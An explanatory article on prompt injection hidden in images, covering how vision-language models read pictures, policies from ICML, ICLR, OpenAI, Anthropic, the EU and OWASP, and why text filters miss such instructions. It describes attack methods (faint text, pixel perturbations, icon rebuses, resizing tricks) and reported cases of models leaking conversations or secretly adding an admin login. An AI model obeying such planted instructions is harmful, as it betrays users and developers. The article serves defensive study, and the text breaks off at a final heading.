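# Instructions Hidden in Images and the Limits of Text-Based Rules on Prompting AI

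## How an AI model can take instructions from a picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. Examples include chatbots that describe photographs and assistants that read scanned invoices or operate a web browser from screenshots. Such a model can follow an instruction in a picture that its user never gave and may not know about. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone not entitled to instruct a model plants an instruction in material the model processes, and the model follows it. In an image injection, the pixels of an image carry the instruction.

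In a well-known early demonstration in October 2023, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside gave GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, a square that looked blank and asked what it said. The model answered that it did not know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora had a 10% sale on. Willison explained in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023) that the square contained instructions for this reply, written in almost the same shade as the background. The Decoder pointed out at the time that people could not see them. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, Goodside offered the square as an unobtrusive background for a web page, where the person affected would have been an ordinary visitor. The episode remains the simplest example of the problem, though it is little evidence of how today's models behave.

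### From pixels to the model's input

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called vectors, not as letters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The model uses the whole sequence of vectors to compute a likely next token, adds that token to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a post by the chipmaker's security testers, describes how Meta's Llama 4 processes a picture. Software resizes the picture, and a vision encoder, a neural network for pictures, turns each small patch of it into a vector. Another component projects these vectors into the same space as the word vectors, so that one model can process both. The user's prompt contains placeholders where the picture belongs. The software replaces them with the picture's vectors, and the model then processes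 text and picture as a single sequence.

In Google's Gemma 3, one image becomes 256 of these vectors, or visual tokens, and they form part of the prompt, as Gu, Sie and colleagues describe in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A blank square yields 256 visual tokens and so does a crowded street. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the combined input as

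e = [e_v ; e_p]

where e_v stands for the vectors from the image, e_p for the vectors from the text prompt, and the semicolon for joining them end to end. The answer depends on all of e. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent model of this type, the only difference from ordinary language modelling is that some of the tokens are vision tokens.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes putting visual tokens in the input as one of several design patterns, and gives its advantage as leaving the language model largely unchanged. But developers have trained that model to follow instructions in its input, which now includes a picture. No step in this design writes out the words in the picture as text, which is one reason checks on written text can miss them.

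### Why nothing marks an order as an order

A chatbot's model receives standing instructions from the operator, requests from the user, and web pages or files that should inform the answer but should not be treated as instructions. Developers try to keep these apart by tagging each stretch of input with its role and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are themselves just tokens in the same sequence as the input they label.

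Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state the problem in general terms. Once the software has turned the input into vectors, no label attached to a vector says whether it came from a trusted source. Tags and delimiters do not fill the gap, because an attacker can forge them. Pant and colleagues then ask how well even a perfect detector could recover the source of a vector, if trusted and untrusted vectors were equally common. Its error rate would be

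½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of vectors differ. It runs from 0, when they have identical distributions, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9 the detector would still be wrong 5% of the time, and an attacker would go looking for exactly those cases.

The overlap this result relies on is obvious at the model's input, where the word "write" has the same vector in an operator's instruction as in a stranger's email. Deeper in the model, the vectors also depend on context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The formula gives no estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

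Visual tokens come from their own encoder and often sit between markers for the start and end of an image, so a model may well be able to detect that a given vector came from a picture. But this does not settle whether the model should follow instructions in the picture. A user might photograph a handwritten list of chores and ask an assistant to work through them, or upload a screenshot of a stranger's web page. Both images arrive as visual tokens, but the user has authorized only the instructions in the list.

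There is experimental evidence that models judge a passage's authority by how it sounds more than by its role tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that only the tags differed. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These experiments used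 text, so the results apply to words in a picture only by analogy.

Models can be designed to include the missing mark. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the vector of every token that the surrounding software has labelled as data, so that a word has a different vector in a document than in an instruction. This cut the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions planted in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method also requires software that can label data in advance. An email program can do this, but a general chatbot often can't, because its user may upload either the list of chores or the stranger's web page.

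In 2023, Willison explained this less technically, saying that language models are gullible and have to be, since they are useful only because they follow instructions.

### The user as attacker and the user as victim

A user can exploit all this against the model by uploading a doctored picture to get answers that the developer has forbidden. This is an attempted jailbreak, in which the attacker and the user are the same person. An outsider can also exploit it against the user, by planting content that the user later shows to the model in good faith. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction early on. It also noted that the outsider's attack can work even if the model has no internet access. A photograph in a job application or a picture in a marketing email is enough, because the user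 gives it to the model when asking about it.

Security researchers usually call the outsider's attack indirect prompt injection. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it as hiding instructions in external content that the model later processes. Direct injection instead puts the instructions explicitly in the prompt. Only the indirect attack is at issue here, because it is the case in which the user needs protection and neither the user nor the model's operator has agreed to anything.

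The damage can go well beyond an unwanted advertisement. Willison also reported a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a cartoon with instructions in its speech bubbles made GPT-4V send a summary of the user's private conversation to a server that Rehberger controlled. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Few incidents have been recorded, according to the same article, and the ranking is evidence of what practitioners worry about rather than of how often attacks happen.

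### Words in the picture and changes to its pixels

Goodside and Rehberger both put words in an image, though Goodside's were faint and Rehberger's were plainly visible. This method works only if the model can read text in images. It failed when Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried it in 2023 on LLaVA and PandaGPT, two early open models. Models have since become much better at reading such text, which makes them more useful with documents but also makes this kind of injection possible.

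Nagaraja and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, would follow instructions drawn into ordinary photographs. With their best inconspicuous version, the model did what the planted instruction asked in 64% of attempts. The set-up helped the attacker because the model received each picture without a question from a user, so the planted instruction had no competing request to override.

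In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep reported that near-invisible words in images could still steer newer models, namely GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, describes one of its tests. A developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, and an instruction in an image made the model also add a login system with administrator access, without telling the developer. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and Davison's article says that success varied between models but gives no rates. The report is therefore evidence that the attack could work on those models, but not of how often it succeeds.

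An attacker can also use a pixel perturbation, a set of small changes to an image's pixel values that shifts a model's answer without forming words a person can easily see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used perturbations where drawn words had failed. Their altered images made PandaGPT produce a phishing message and made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of a conversation, though LLaVA could still answer questions about the picture. These were proofs of concept with considerable limits. The researchers had full access to the models' inner workings and did not try to make the changes invisible. In the longer conversations, the planted instruction also appeared in the model's first reply, where the user could read it.

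Yang and colleagues have since removed some of those limits. They prepared their images on publicly available models and tested them on models whose internals the attacker could not inspect. The target model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's in 66% of attempts, without any change to the wording of the user's request. However, their attacker knows that request in advance, and someone who posts a picture on a website usually would not.

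The distinction matters for defence because a person or program could in principle find and read drawn words, but not a perturbation. A few attacks use neither words nor perturbations. NVIDIA's testers showed models rows of icons that spelled out a command as a rebus, and the models worked out the command and acted on it. Anybody can see the icons, but a person may not recognise them as an order.

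### Manipulation, stealth and the reach of a rule

Behavioural manipulation means changing what a model says or does, and through it what people believe or decide, without their knowledge. In a mild case, Goodside imagines a visitor who hears about a sale from an apparently neutral assistant. Willison mentions a more serious case, in which Daniel Feldman tried a similar trick on an image of a résumé. That trick would mislead a recruiter and might harm another applicant who never used the system.

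The stealth of an injection is how well it escapes the notice of a particular observer. A human reader would miss the instructions hidden in Goodside's square, but a program that amplifies faint contrasts might detect them. When an AI agent fetches an image by itself during a task, there may be no human observer to hide the instructions from. An attacker's need to hide them from people therefore depends largely on the injection surface, which is any route by which content from outsiders reaches the model, including web text, attachments, figures in a document, and screenshots that an agent takes as it works.

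Organisations that forbid hidden instructions to AI systems may have had only written text in mind. A text-level rule is a prohibition that is worded for written text, or that people enforce only by inspecting written text. There is a gap in wording if the rule does not mention images, a gap in enforcement if it covers images but nobody checks them, and a gap in compliance if the model follows an instruction in an image despite the rule. Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. For example, a publisher can add the word "images" to its policy without anyone checking the figures, and the new wording will not change how the model that reads those figures behaves.

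## What rules against hidden instructions say about images

Most rules against hidden instructions were a response to text, but the prominent ones mostly cover images too. Two machine-learning conferences have rules for authors, OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models, the European Union has its AI Act, and OWASP maintains a definition of prompt injection. None of these is limited to written text, and some name images outright. Their wording is weaker on pixel perturbations, which contain no words, and on instructions that anyone can see.

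### Rules for authors and reviewers

In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement on hidden prompts to its conduct rules, *Publication Ethics*. Under the statement, submitting a paper with a "hidden" prompt intended to get a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct, even if the prompt does not work. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models, and it compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes.

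The offence requires a prompt, concealment and intent on the author's part, none of which depends on the medium. If an author writes a request for praise in faint letters across the background of a chart, the rule applies just as it does to white text on a white page. It is less clear whether the rule covers a tiny but legible sentence in the corner of a crowded diagram, because ICML put "hidden" in quotation marks and did not define it. The literal wording does not cover an instruction in plain view, even if its author wanted the same result.

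A perturbation is hidden, but it may not be a prompt. An author could argue that a prompt, in everyday use, is a request in words, and that a figure without words contains none. In technical use, a prompt is the input that a model responds to, which includes the vectors from an image. ICML's reason for the rule is that hidden prompts are an attempt to subvert peer review, which favours the broader reading. A committee could reasonably apply the rule to a perturbation, but the author would have a defence that someone who used white text would not.

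The program chairs of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) wrote that hidden prompt injections "usually take the form of invisible text", and gave white text on a white background as an example. The word "usually" allows for other forms, so a request for a good review hidden inside a figure would also count. The chairs treat inserting such a request as attempted collusion. If a reviewer's language model then produces a positive review, they hold both author and reviewer responsible for collusion. Either offence violates the conference's Code of Ethics and can lead to rejection of the paper.

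Perturbations fit this policy less well than ICML's. The chairs call the conduct collusion because the author is "explicitly requesting and receiving a positive review", but someone who alters a figure's pixels has not explicitly requested anything. The chairs could instead cite the Code's ban on falsifying data or misrepresenting results, but that ban would be hard to apply if the altered figure still shows the same data to every human reader.

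Another part of ICLR's policy, which applies regardless of medium, makes reviewers responsible for the content of their reviews, including any falsehoods that a language model introduced. A reviewer who submits a model's undeserved praise is responsible for it whether the cause was white text, a doctored figure or an ordinary mistake by the model. Enforcing this rule doesn't require identifying the cause, but someone still has to notice that the review is wrong.

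### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks whose instructions a model should follow in a "chain of command". The Spec's own unalterable rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. At the bottom is a category called "No Authority", which contains tool outputs, quoted or untrusted text, and "multimodal data", OpenAI's term for content such as images and audio. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a way to resolve conflicts between instructions from different sources.

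OpenAI's rule explicitly covers images. A model should treat an instruction in a picture as information about the picture, not as something to carry out. The rule has covered images since its first version, which OpenAI published in May 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, including the words "multimodal data".

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. The *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule among the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concerned teenagers and the handling of false premises. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a larger revision, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally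 unchanged", though this judgement concerns the ranking as a whole, not the words on multimodal data. He also reports that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. In the 2025 version it was one of several ways a model might end up with the wrong goal.

#### Markings made for text

OpenAI also advises developers to mark material that the model should not obey. It recommends a special block called untrusted_text where available, and otherwise YAML, JSON or XML, which are standard formats for structured text. All of these are containers for text, but that doesn't necessarily mean the advice overlooks images.

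But an image does not need the marking. In the 2025 Spec, each piece of a message is text, untrusted text or multimodal data, so a picture is already a separate kind of content and has no authority whether or not the developer wraps it. That separation is lost when software turns the picture into text. Suppose a company's expenses program uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the words in an image into text, then pastes the result into its request to the model. If the developer forgets the wrapping, a sentence from a stranger's receipt becomes plain text in the developer's own message, where the Spec gives instructions authority. OpenAI asks the model to guess where such unmarked material begins and ends and to treat it as quoted, but describes this only as a best effort.

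#### When a picture may instruct

Sometimes a user wants the model to follow instructions in an image. A photograph of a handwritten chore list has no authority by itself, but a typed request to work through the list can give it some, because the Spec allows instructions to delegate authority to multimodal data. If the user uploads the photograph and types nothing, the model has to infer what the user wants. In the Spec's example of a user who sends only an image, the user is hoping for a description.

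Agents complicate this further because the screenshots they take while working are tool outputs, and in October 2025 OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority. Otherwise a coding assistant could not follow the notes that a project's programmers leave for one another. Models should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects.

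DeepKeep's test belongs to this last group. In it, an image made a model add a login system with administrator access to a website. The planted instruction concerned the website the user wanted built, so the model could not dismiss it as unrelated, and under the Spec it should have asked the user. An attacker who makes an instruction look like part of the job therefore gets more leeway than the label "No Authority" suggests. Agents probably can't be useful without some such leeway.

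The rule helps least with perturbations. They are multimodal data, so they have no authority. But the Spec tells the model to treat instructions in such data as information, and the model can do this only if it recognises them as instructions. A perturbation changes how the model processes the picture, and it may contain nothing the model could identify as an instruction.

#### A public test for text only

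OpenAI has published a test of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements, with another model grading each answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of cases. However, the conversations contain only text, and they represent everyday use rather than attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe write that OpenAI plans to add images and for now measures that behaviour internally. OpenAI's rule covers images, but outsiders cannot use this score to judge whether models follow it there, so as far as they can see, there is a gap in enforcement.

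### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes instructions by who gives them. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, companies that build products on Claude, and users. It should treat any instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to help.

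The examples for this rule do not include images, but they are only examples. A scanned letter is a document, and an agent's screenshot is a tool output. It would make no sense to read the rule as protecting a user from an instruction in an email's text but not from the same instruction in an attached picture.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. For images, the more practical difference is that OpenAI sorts text by format and Anthropic sorts it by source. Under OpenAI's rule, typed text from a user counts as an instruction, but text in a picture doesn't unless somebody delegates authority to it. This is easy to state and test, but the handwritten list of chores needs an exception. Anthropic's approach can more naturally treat the list as the user's own words. But Claude must then work out who wrote the words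 in a picture, and nothing in its input reliably marks that. In ordinary use the two approaches probably lead to similar behaviour, because OpenAI also asks its models to use judgement.

### The EU AI Act and OWASP's definition

ICML requires authors to comply with the EU AI Act where it applies. It summarises Article 5(1)(a) of the Act as banning AI systems that manipulate people's decisions "subliminally or deceptively" and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025.

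The article, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies only when someone places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

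None of these conditions depends on text. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives images that people cannot perceive as an example of a subliminal technique. But those images influence a person's mind directly, whereas an image injection influences the model, and the person then reads an answer that looks normal. If the article applies, the reason is more likely to be that the answer is deceptive than that the image is invisible.

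The requirement of significant harm excludes mild cases. Riley Goodside's square, which made a chatbot announce a sale at a cosmetics chain, would hardly qualify. A doctored résumé is more likely to qualify, because the article also covers harm to people other than the one deceived, such as a stronger applicant who misses out on the job.

It is harder to say whom the article would hold responsible. It applies to those who supply or use an AI system, and a stranger who posts a doctored picture does not obviously do either. The supplier may not have intended to manipulate anyone, and Recital 29 says it may not be possible to assume intent where the distortion comes from outside factors that the supplier could not reasonably foresee or control. Researchers have publicly demonstrated image injection since 2023, so a supplier would now struggle to call it unforeseeable, but that alone does not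 make the supplier a manipulator. The article covers images, but it is difficult to apply to the attacker, as it would be if the instructions were hidden in text.

OWASP's definition is the clearest on images. In the 2025 edition of its list of risks, prompt injection occurs when prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. People need not be able to see or read the injected content, as long as the model processes it, and OWASP mentions instructions hidden in an image that accompanies harmless text. Because the definition depends on the effect on the model, it can include perturbations as well as faint words. However, OWASP is describing a risk, not forbidding anything, and its definition can be broad because nobody loses a publication or pays a fine under it.

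Not all rules against hidden instructions omit images, as these documents show. But these are prominent documents by organisations that know the subject well, and a small journal's rules or a company's internal policy may well be narrower. Anyone who claims that a particular rule omits images has to read that rule first.

### How to word a rule for every medium

A rule that lists forbidden techniques has to be amended whenever attackers find a new one. ICML wrote its statement after finding hidden prompts in submissions, and because the statement applies according to an instruction's purpose, it already covers most instructions in figures. It would also be odd to treat two authors differently because one put a sentence in the margin and the other put the same sentence in a chart.

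Rules can also distinguish between hidden instructions by their purpose, which a simple ban on invisible text would not do. ICML forbids authors from hiding an instruction to win praise, but expressly allows them to hide one to reveal whether a reviewer has had a language model do the review.

The objection to broad wording is that it is vague. Purpose alone cannot be the test, because every author wants a favourable review, and a clear, attractive figure may well help to get one from a person or a model. The rule must also specify what makes the method wrong. Effect alone cannot be the test either, because an image might shift a model's answer by accident, perhaps through a poor scan, and its author would have done nothing wrong.

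Broadly worded rules can also forbid honest uses. In *Publish to Perish*, a study of hidden text that steers machine-written reviews, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attacker with different motives and note that not all are malicious. A security paper may need to print examples of the attack it studies. Web pages routinely contain picture descriptions that most visitors never see but that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind people. A ban on everything that machines can read and people cannot see would forbid those descriptions.

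Misuse of a perturbation is also harder to prove. The purpose of words in a figure is usually clear, but with a perturbation, a committee would have to show that the altered pixels push models towards praise and that the author altered them on purpose. This is a good reason to expect few convictions, but not to leave perturbations out of the rule. If the rule omitted them, an author could admit to deliberately using one and still have broken no rule against it.

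A conference could meet most of these objections with wording such as this:

> Submissions must not contain anything, in any medium, that tells an AI system how to assess them or is meant to sway one in a way a human reader would not notice. This applies even if the material contains no words or does not work. Material that the organisers have approved in advance, such as a test for undisclosed AI reviewing or an example in a paper about attacks, is exempt.

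The first part covers instructions in plain view, which ICML's word "hidden" leaves out. The second covers perturbations but not ordinary persuasion, because a good argument or a clear chart openly influences human readers too. Because of the words "meant to", an author who reuses somebody else's doctored figure in good faith would not break the rule. Honest authors could proceed by getting approval in advance, which a cheat could not request without revealing the scheme. The rule would mean some extra work for organisers and for authors who set traps for AI reviewers, who need not notify anyone under ICML's statement. Committees would still have to decide what a human reader would notice.

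The same wording would not work for a model, which can rarely know why somebody made a picture. A rule for models can depend on the source of an instruction instead. Under such a rule, only the operator and the user could give instructions, and the model would treat everything else, in any medium, as information unless one of them had asked the model to follow it. This covers words in pictures, but a model can't apply it to a perturbation it doesn't notice.

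For that case the rule also has to depend on the effect of the model's next action. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article on the October 2026 Model Spec, reports an example from the Spec. An agent pays bills automatically, but asks the user before paying if the bank details have changed. The agent does not need to detect an attack, because it would ask regardless of whether the new details came from an email, a scanned invoice, or its own misreading of an account number in a perturbed image.

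OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything, so such checks are best kept for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Mowshowitz notes that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI also moved its general rule on side effects down to the level that users can override. Users may therefore be able to turn off some of these checks, but an instruction in an image should not be able to, because it has no authority to override anything.

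## Why checks on text miss instructions in images

A rule can cover images while the software that enforces it processes only text. An instruction in a picture never reaches that software, so the software can miss it even when it works correctly.

### From upload to model

Suppose a purchasing officer receives a supplier's proposal as a PDF, with a few pages of text and a bar chart, and uploads it to an AI assistant to get a summary. Many systems would process the file in roughly these steps:

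1. The assistant's software receives the file, which contains instructions for drawing characters, shapes and pictures on each page.
2. An extraction program collects the characters and puts them together as plain text.
3. A filter searches this text for anything that resembles an instruction to an AI system, and stops the file if it finds something.
4. A rendering program draws each page as an image, as it would for a screen or a printer.
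5. The model receives the extracted text together with the page images.

The filter checks only the extracted text, but the model also receives the page image. If the bar chart is a picture and the supplier has written an instruction into it, the extracted text does not contain that instruction, so the filter passes the file and the model receives the instruction in the image.

According to their developer guides, *PDF support* and *File inputs*, two large providers, Anthropic and OpenAI, convert every page of a PDF into an image and give it to the model alongside the page's text. For Word documents and PowerPoint slides, OpenAI's system extracts only the text and leaves out embedded pictures and charts, so OpenAI advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first.

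This is sensible advice for anyone who wants an accurate summary. It also means that the model receives the pictures in a set of slides if the file is a PDF, but not if it is a PowerPoint file. A company that tested its assistant only with PowerPoint files would have learned nothing about how it handles instructions in the pictures of a PDF. Both guides describe the interfaces that developers build on, and a finished product may add other processing steps.

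Switching to a newer model can also change what reaches it. OpenAI lets developers choose how much visual detail page images keep, and the default is low for older models and high for GPT-5.6 and later ones. A developer who relies on the default when upgrading may start sending the model small print that the older model could not read, while the text filter still receives the same text.

Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a Taiwanese article for software developers, notes that every conversion can alter the content. A person sees a finished layout, but the model may receive text without its colour or position, or a reduced copy of a picture. Some systems also pass on file names and descriptions that the user never sees. Vivian suggests asking two questions, which few purchasing officers could answer about their own assistant: which version the system relies on when the text and the picture disagree,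 and whether the user can see what the model received.

How the author put the words into the file determines which version contains them:

| Content of the file | In the extracted text | Visible to a person on the page | In the page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes | No | No |
| Clear words inside a figure | No | Yes | Yes |
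| Faint words inside a figure | No | Hardly | Yes, though the model may fail to read them |

The entries for figures apply to figures made of pixels, such as photographs or screenshots. Plotting software often stores chart labels as characters, which an extraction program collects like any other text.

A filter on the proposal's extracted text receives any white text but not the words in a figure. An organisation that has dealt with white text this way has therefore done nothing about figures. Someone who reads a printout of the proposal will find clear words in a figure, but will miss the white text.

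### When the hidden words do reach the filter

White text should be easier for a text filter to catch than instructions in an image, but the filter still has to recognise that something is wrong. That would have been difficult in a trial Howard (2026) describes in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. Howard gave two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz with five problems and asked each for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked the same on the page, but its extractable text included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Both assistants solved five problems in the first version and six in the second.

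The second version also contained hidden requests to AI systems, including one for the model's provider and version and one for a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with either of these. Codex wrote that it was treating "embedded AI-directed notes" as content and not as instructions, yet it solved the sixth problem. Claude said that the sixth problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness.

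A text filter might have flagged the request for a signature, but a quadratic equation in an algebra quiz is not suspicious. The only sign of trouble was that the equation was missing from the visible page, which a filter that receives only the extracted text cannot detect. Claude evidently could detect it, which fits Anthropic's account of how Claude processes PDFs, although Howard did not control how either assistant handled the file. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the trial gives no failure rate. The result still matters because an extra line in an order form, unlike an extra quiz problem, might do harm.

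Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, reports a better outcome with more conspicuous instructions. Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from ordinary visitors, and then asked an AI system at home about the service. The instructions included running a command, emailing configuration files to an outside address, and saying that the £52 subscription was free.

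Text extraction discarded two of the six instructions, one in a comment in the page's code and one in the written description of an image. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, like the collection days. Saxton asked the question in three ways, one through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and acted on none of them.

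This was one page and one system, and the next page will use different wording. Saxton therefore relies on a separate program, not the model's good behaviour, to block any agent that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of its task. The block works without anybody recognising the instruction, so it would work equally well for an instruction in an image.

The trial provides little evidence about images, because Saxton's system processed the page as text and words drawn in a picture would never have reached the model. An agent that works from screenshots has the opposite exposure, since its screenshots show words in a banner or a photograph but not white text on a white background. A good result with one kind of agent is therefore no reason to trust the other.

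### What OCR adds and what it misses

A system can run OCR on every page image and pass the extracted text through the filter before the model receives anything. Clear words inside a figure then no longer bypass the filter, which may be enough to stop someone who has simply typed a sentence into a chart.

OCR can also help with white text. Its output from a page image is roughly what a person could read on the page, so a program can compare it with the extracted text and report anything that appears in only one of them. This comparison would probably have caught Howard's sixth problem, which a search for suspicious wording would have missed. It would also produce false alarms, because OCR makes mistakes and files contain legitimate invisible text, such as picture descriptions for blind readers.

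Even when OCR works perfectly, the filter still has to separate malicious instructions from harmless ones. Many pictures contain harmless instructions, such as those on road signs, recipe cards, buttons and assembly guides. A filter that blocked every image containing an instruction would be unusable, and one that blocked only instructions mentioning AI would miss any malicious instruction that looks like part of the task.

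OCR also fails to extract some instructions at all. It may miss faint words that a vision-language model can read. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian trade report, attributes this to OCR matching characters against expected patterns, while a model interprets the picture more broadly. Other images contain no words to extract and convey a request through icons, like the rebus NVIDIA's testers used, or through pixel perturbations.

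OCR-based checks still catch the crudest attacks, which need no technical skill, but they cannot establish that an image is free of instructions. Classifiers that inspect the image itself and detectors for manipulated figures are meant to catch some of what OCR misses. NVIDIA concludes that OCR-based checks are becoming ineffective, and recommends monitoring the model's output and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion is too harsh if it means that organisations should drop OCR.

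#### Images that change after the check

Many systems resize an image before the model processes it, which can reveal words that were unreadable when the image was checked. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, using 300 test images and four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a deliberately extreme test, the models reported the hidden words after resizing but not before in 59% of cases on average. With milder resizing, the average fell to between 6% and 18%.

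A model can also report hidden words without following them. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages used by AI agents, the agents detected the hidden instructions more often, but the attack changed their behaviour in only about 4% of cases. The problem is real but, on this evidence, fairly small.

Much of it should also be avoidable. According to *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a guide from the software company Stream, Anthropic's system automatically shrinks images above a certain size, and the limit is higher for newer models. Customers cannot inspect the reduced copy, but they can shrink the image below the limit first and then give the same file to the check and the model.

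Zhao and colleagues also propose a detector that compares what a model reads in the same image at different sizes. In a separate test, it cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had one round to adapt to the detector, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15%. The detector rejected none of the harmless images in the comparison. A determined attacker could adapt over more rounds, so the 15% figure is probably still optimistic.

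#### DeepKeep's claim about OCR

DeepKeep, the security company behind the test in which a model secretly added a login system to a website, says OCR software could not correctly read the words in one version of its attack, InkJect. In the other version, the words looked like a blank image to people and ordinary scanners. The attacker leaves an image in a public collection of program code and waits for somebody's AI agent to retrieve it during routine work.

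Antipov, who summarises a post on DeepKeep's own blog, reports that all four models in the test carried out the instructions in both variants, and that they would have refused the same commands in ordinary text. This is consistent with Davison's report that success varied if every model complied at least once and some complied more often than others. Neither writer gives success rates, the number of attempts or the name of the OCR software.

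A model can plausibly read words that OCR misses, since this follows from how the two programs work. The evidence is less convincing for the claim that models refuse an instruction in text but obey it in an image, a conclusion that would also help DeepKeep's sales. Testing that claim would require putting the same instruction into the same repository, once in a text file and once in an image, and counting how often each model complied over many runs.

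### The same requests as text and as images

In April 2026, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg made a comparison of this kind in *Reading Between the Pixels*, using harmful requests rather than planted instructions. They took 1,000 requests from a public collection of attacks on AI models, which covers topics such as misinformation and malicious use. They sent each request to four models as ordinary text. They also sent it as a picture of the same text, in twelve text sizes, with a short typed message telling the model to follow the instructions in the image.

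GPT-4o graded the answers. It counted an attack as successful if the answer contained anything that could help someone with harmful intent, even if the answer also included warnings. This is a strict standard for the models, so all the success rates look high.

| Model | Success rate as text | Success rate as an image, at the most successful text size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
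| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Presenting requests as images instead of text does not always help an attacker. Images did worse than text by a factor of almost five on GPT-4o and about two on Claude. They did somewhat worse on Mistral, and the medium made practically no difference on Qwen. The comparison even favours images, because the table reports the best of twelve attempts to present each set of requests as images but only one attempt to present it as text.

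Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite. In *MM-SafetyBench*, a test that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, pictures of text could raise the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 77%. Another cited result is a success rate of 82.5% for such pictures across six open models. The usual explanation was that developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests in text and had paid less attention to images. The results for GPT-4o and Claude suggest that this is no longer true of every model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

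#### Why images did worse

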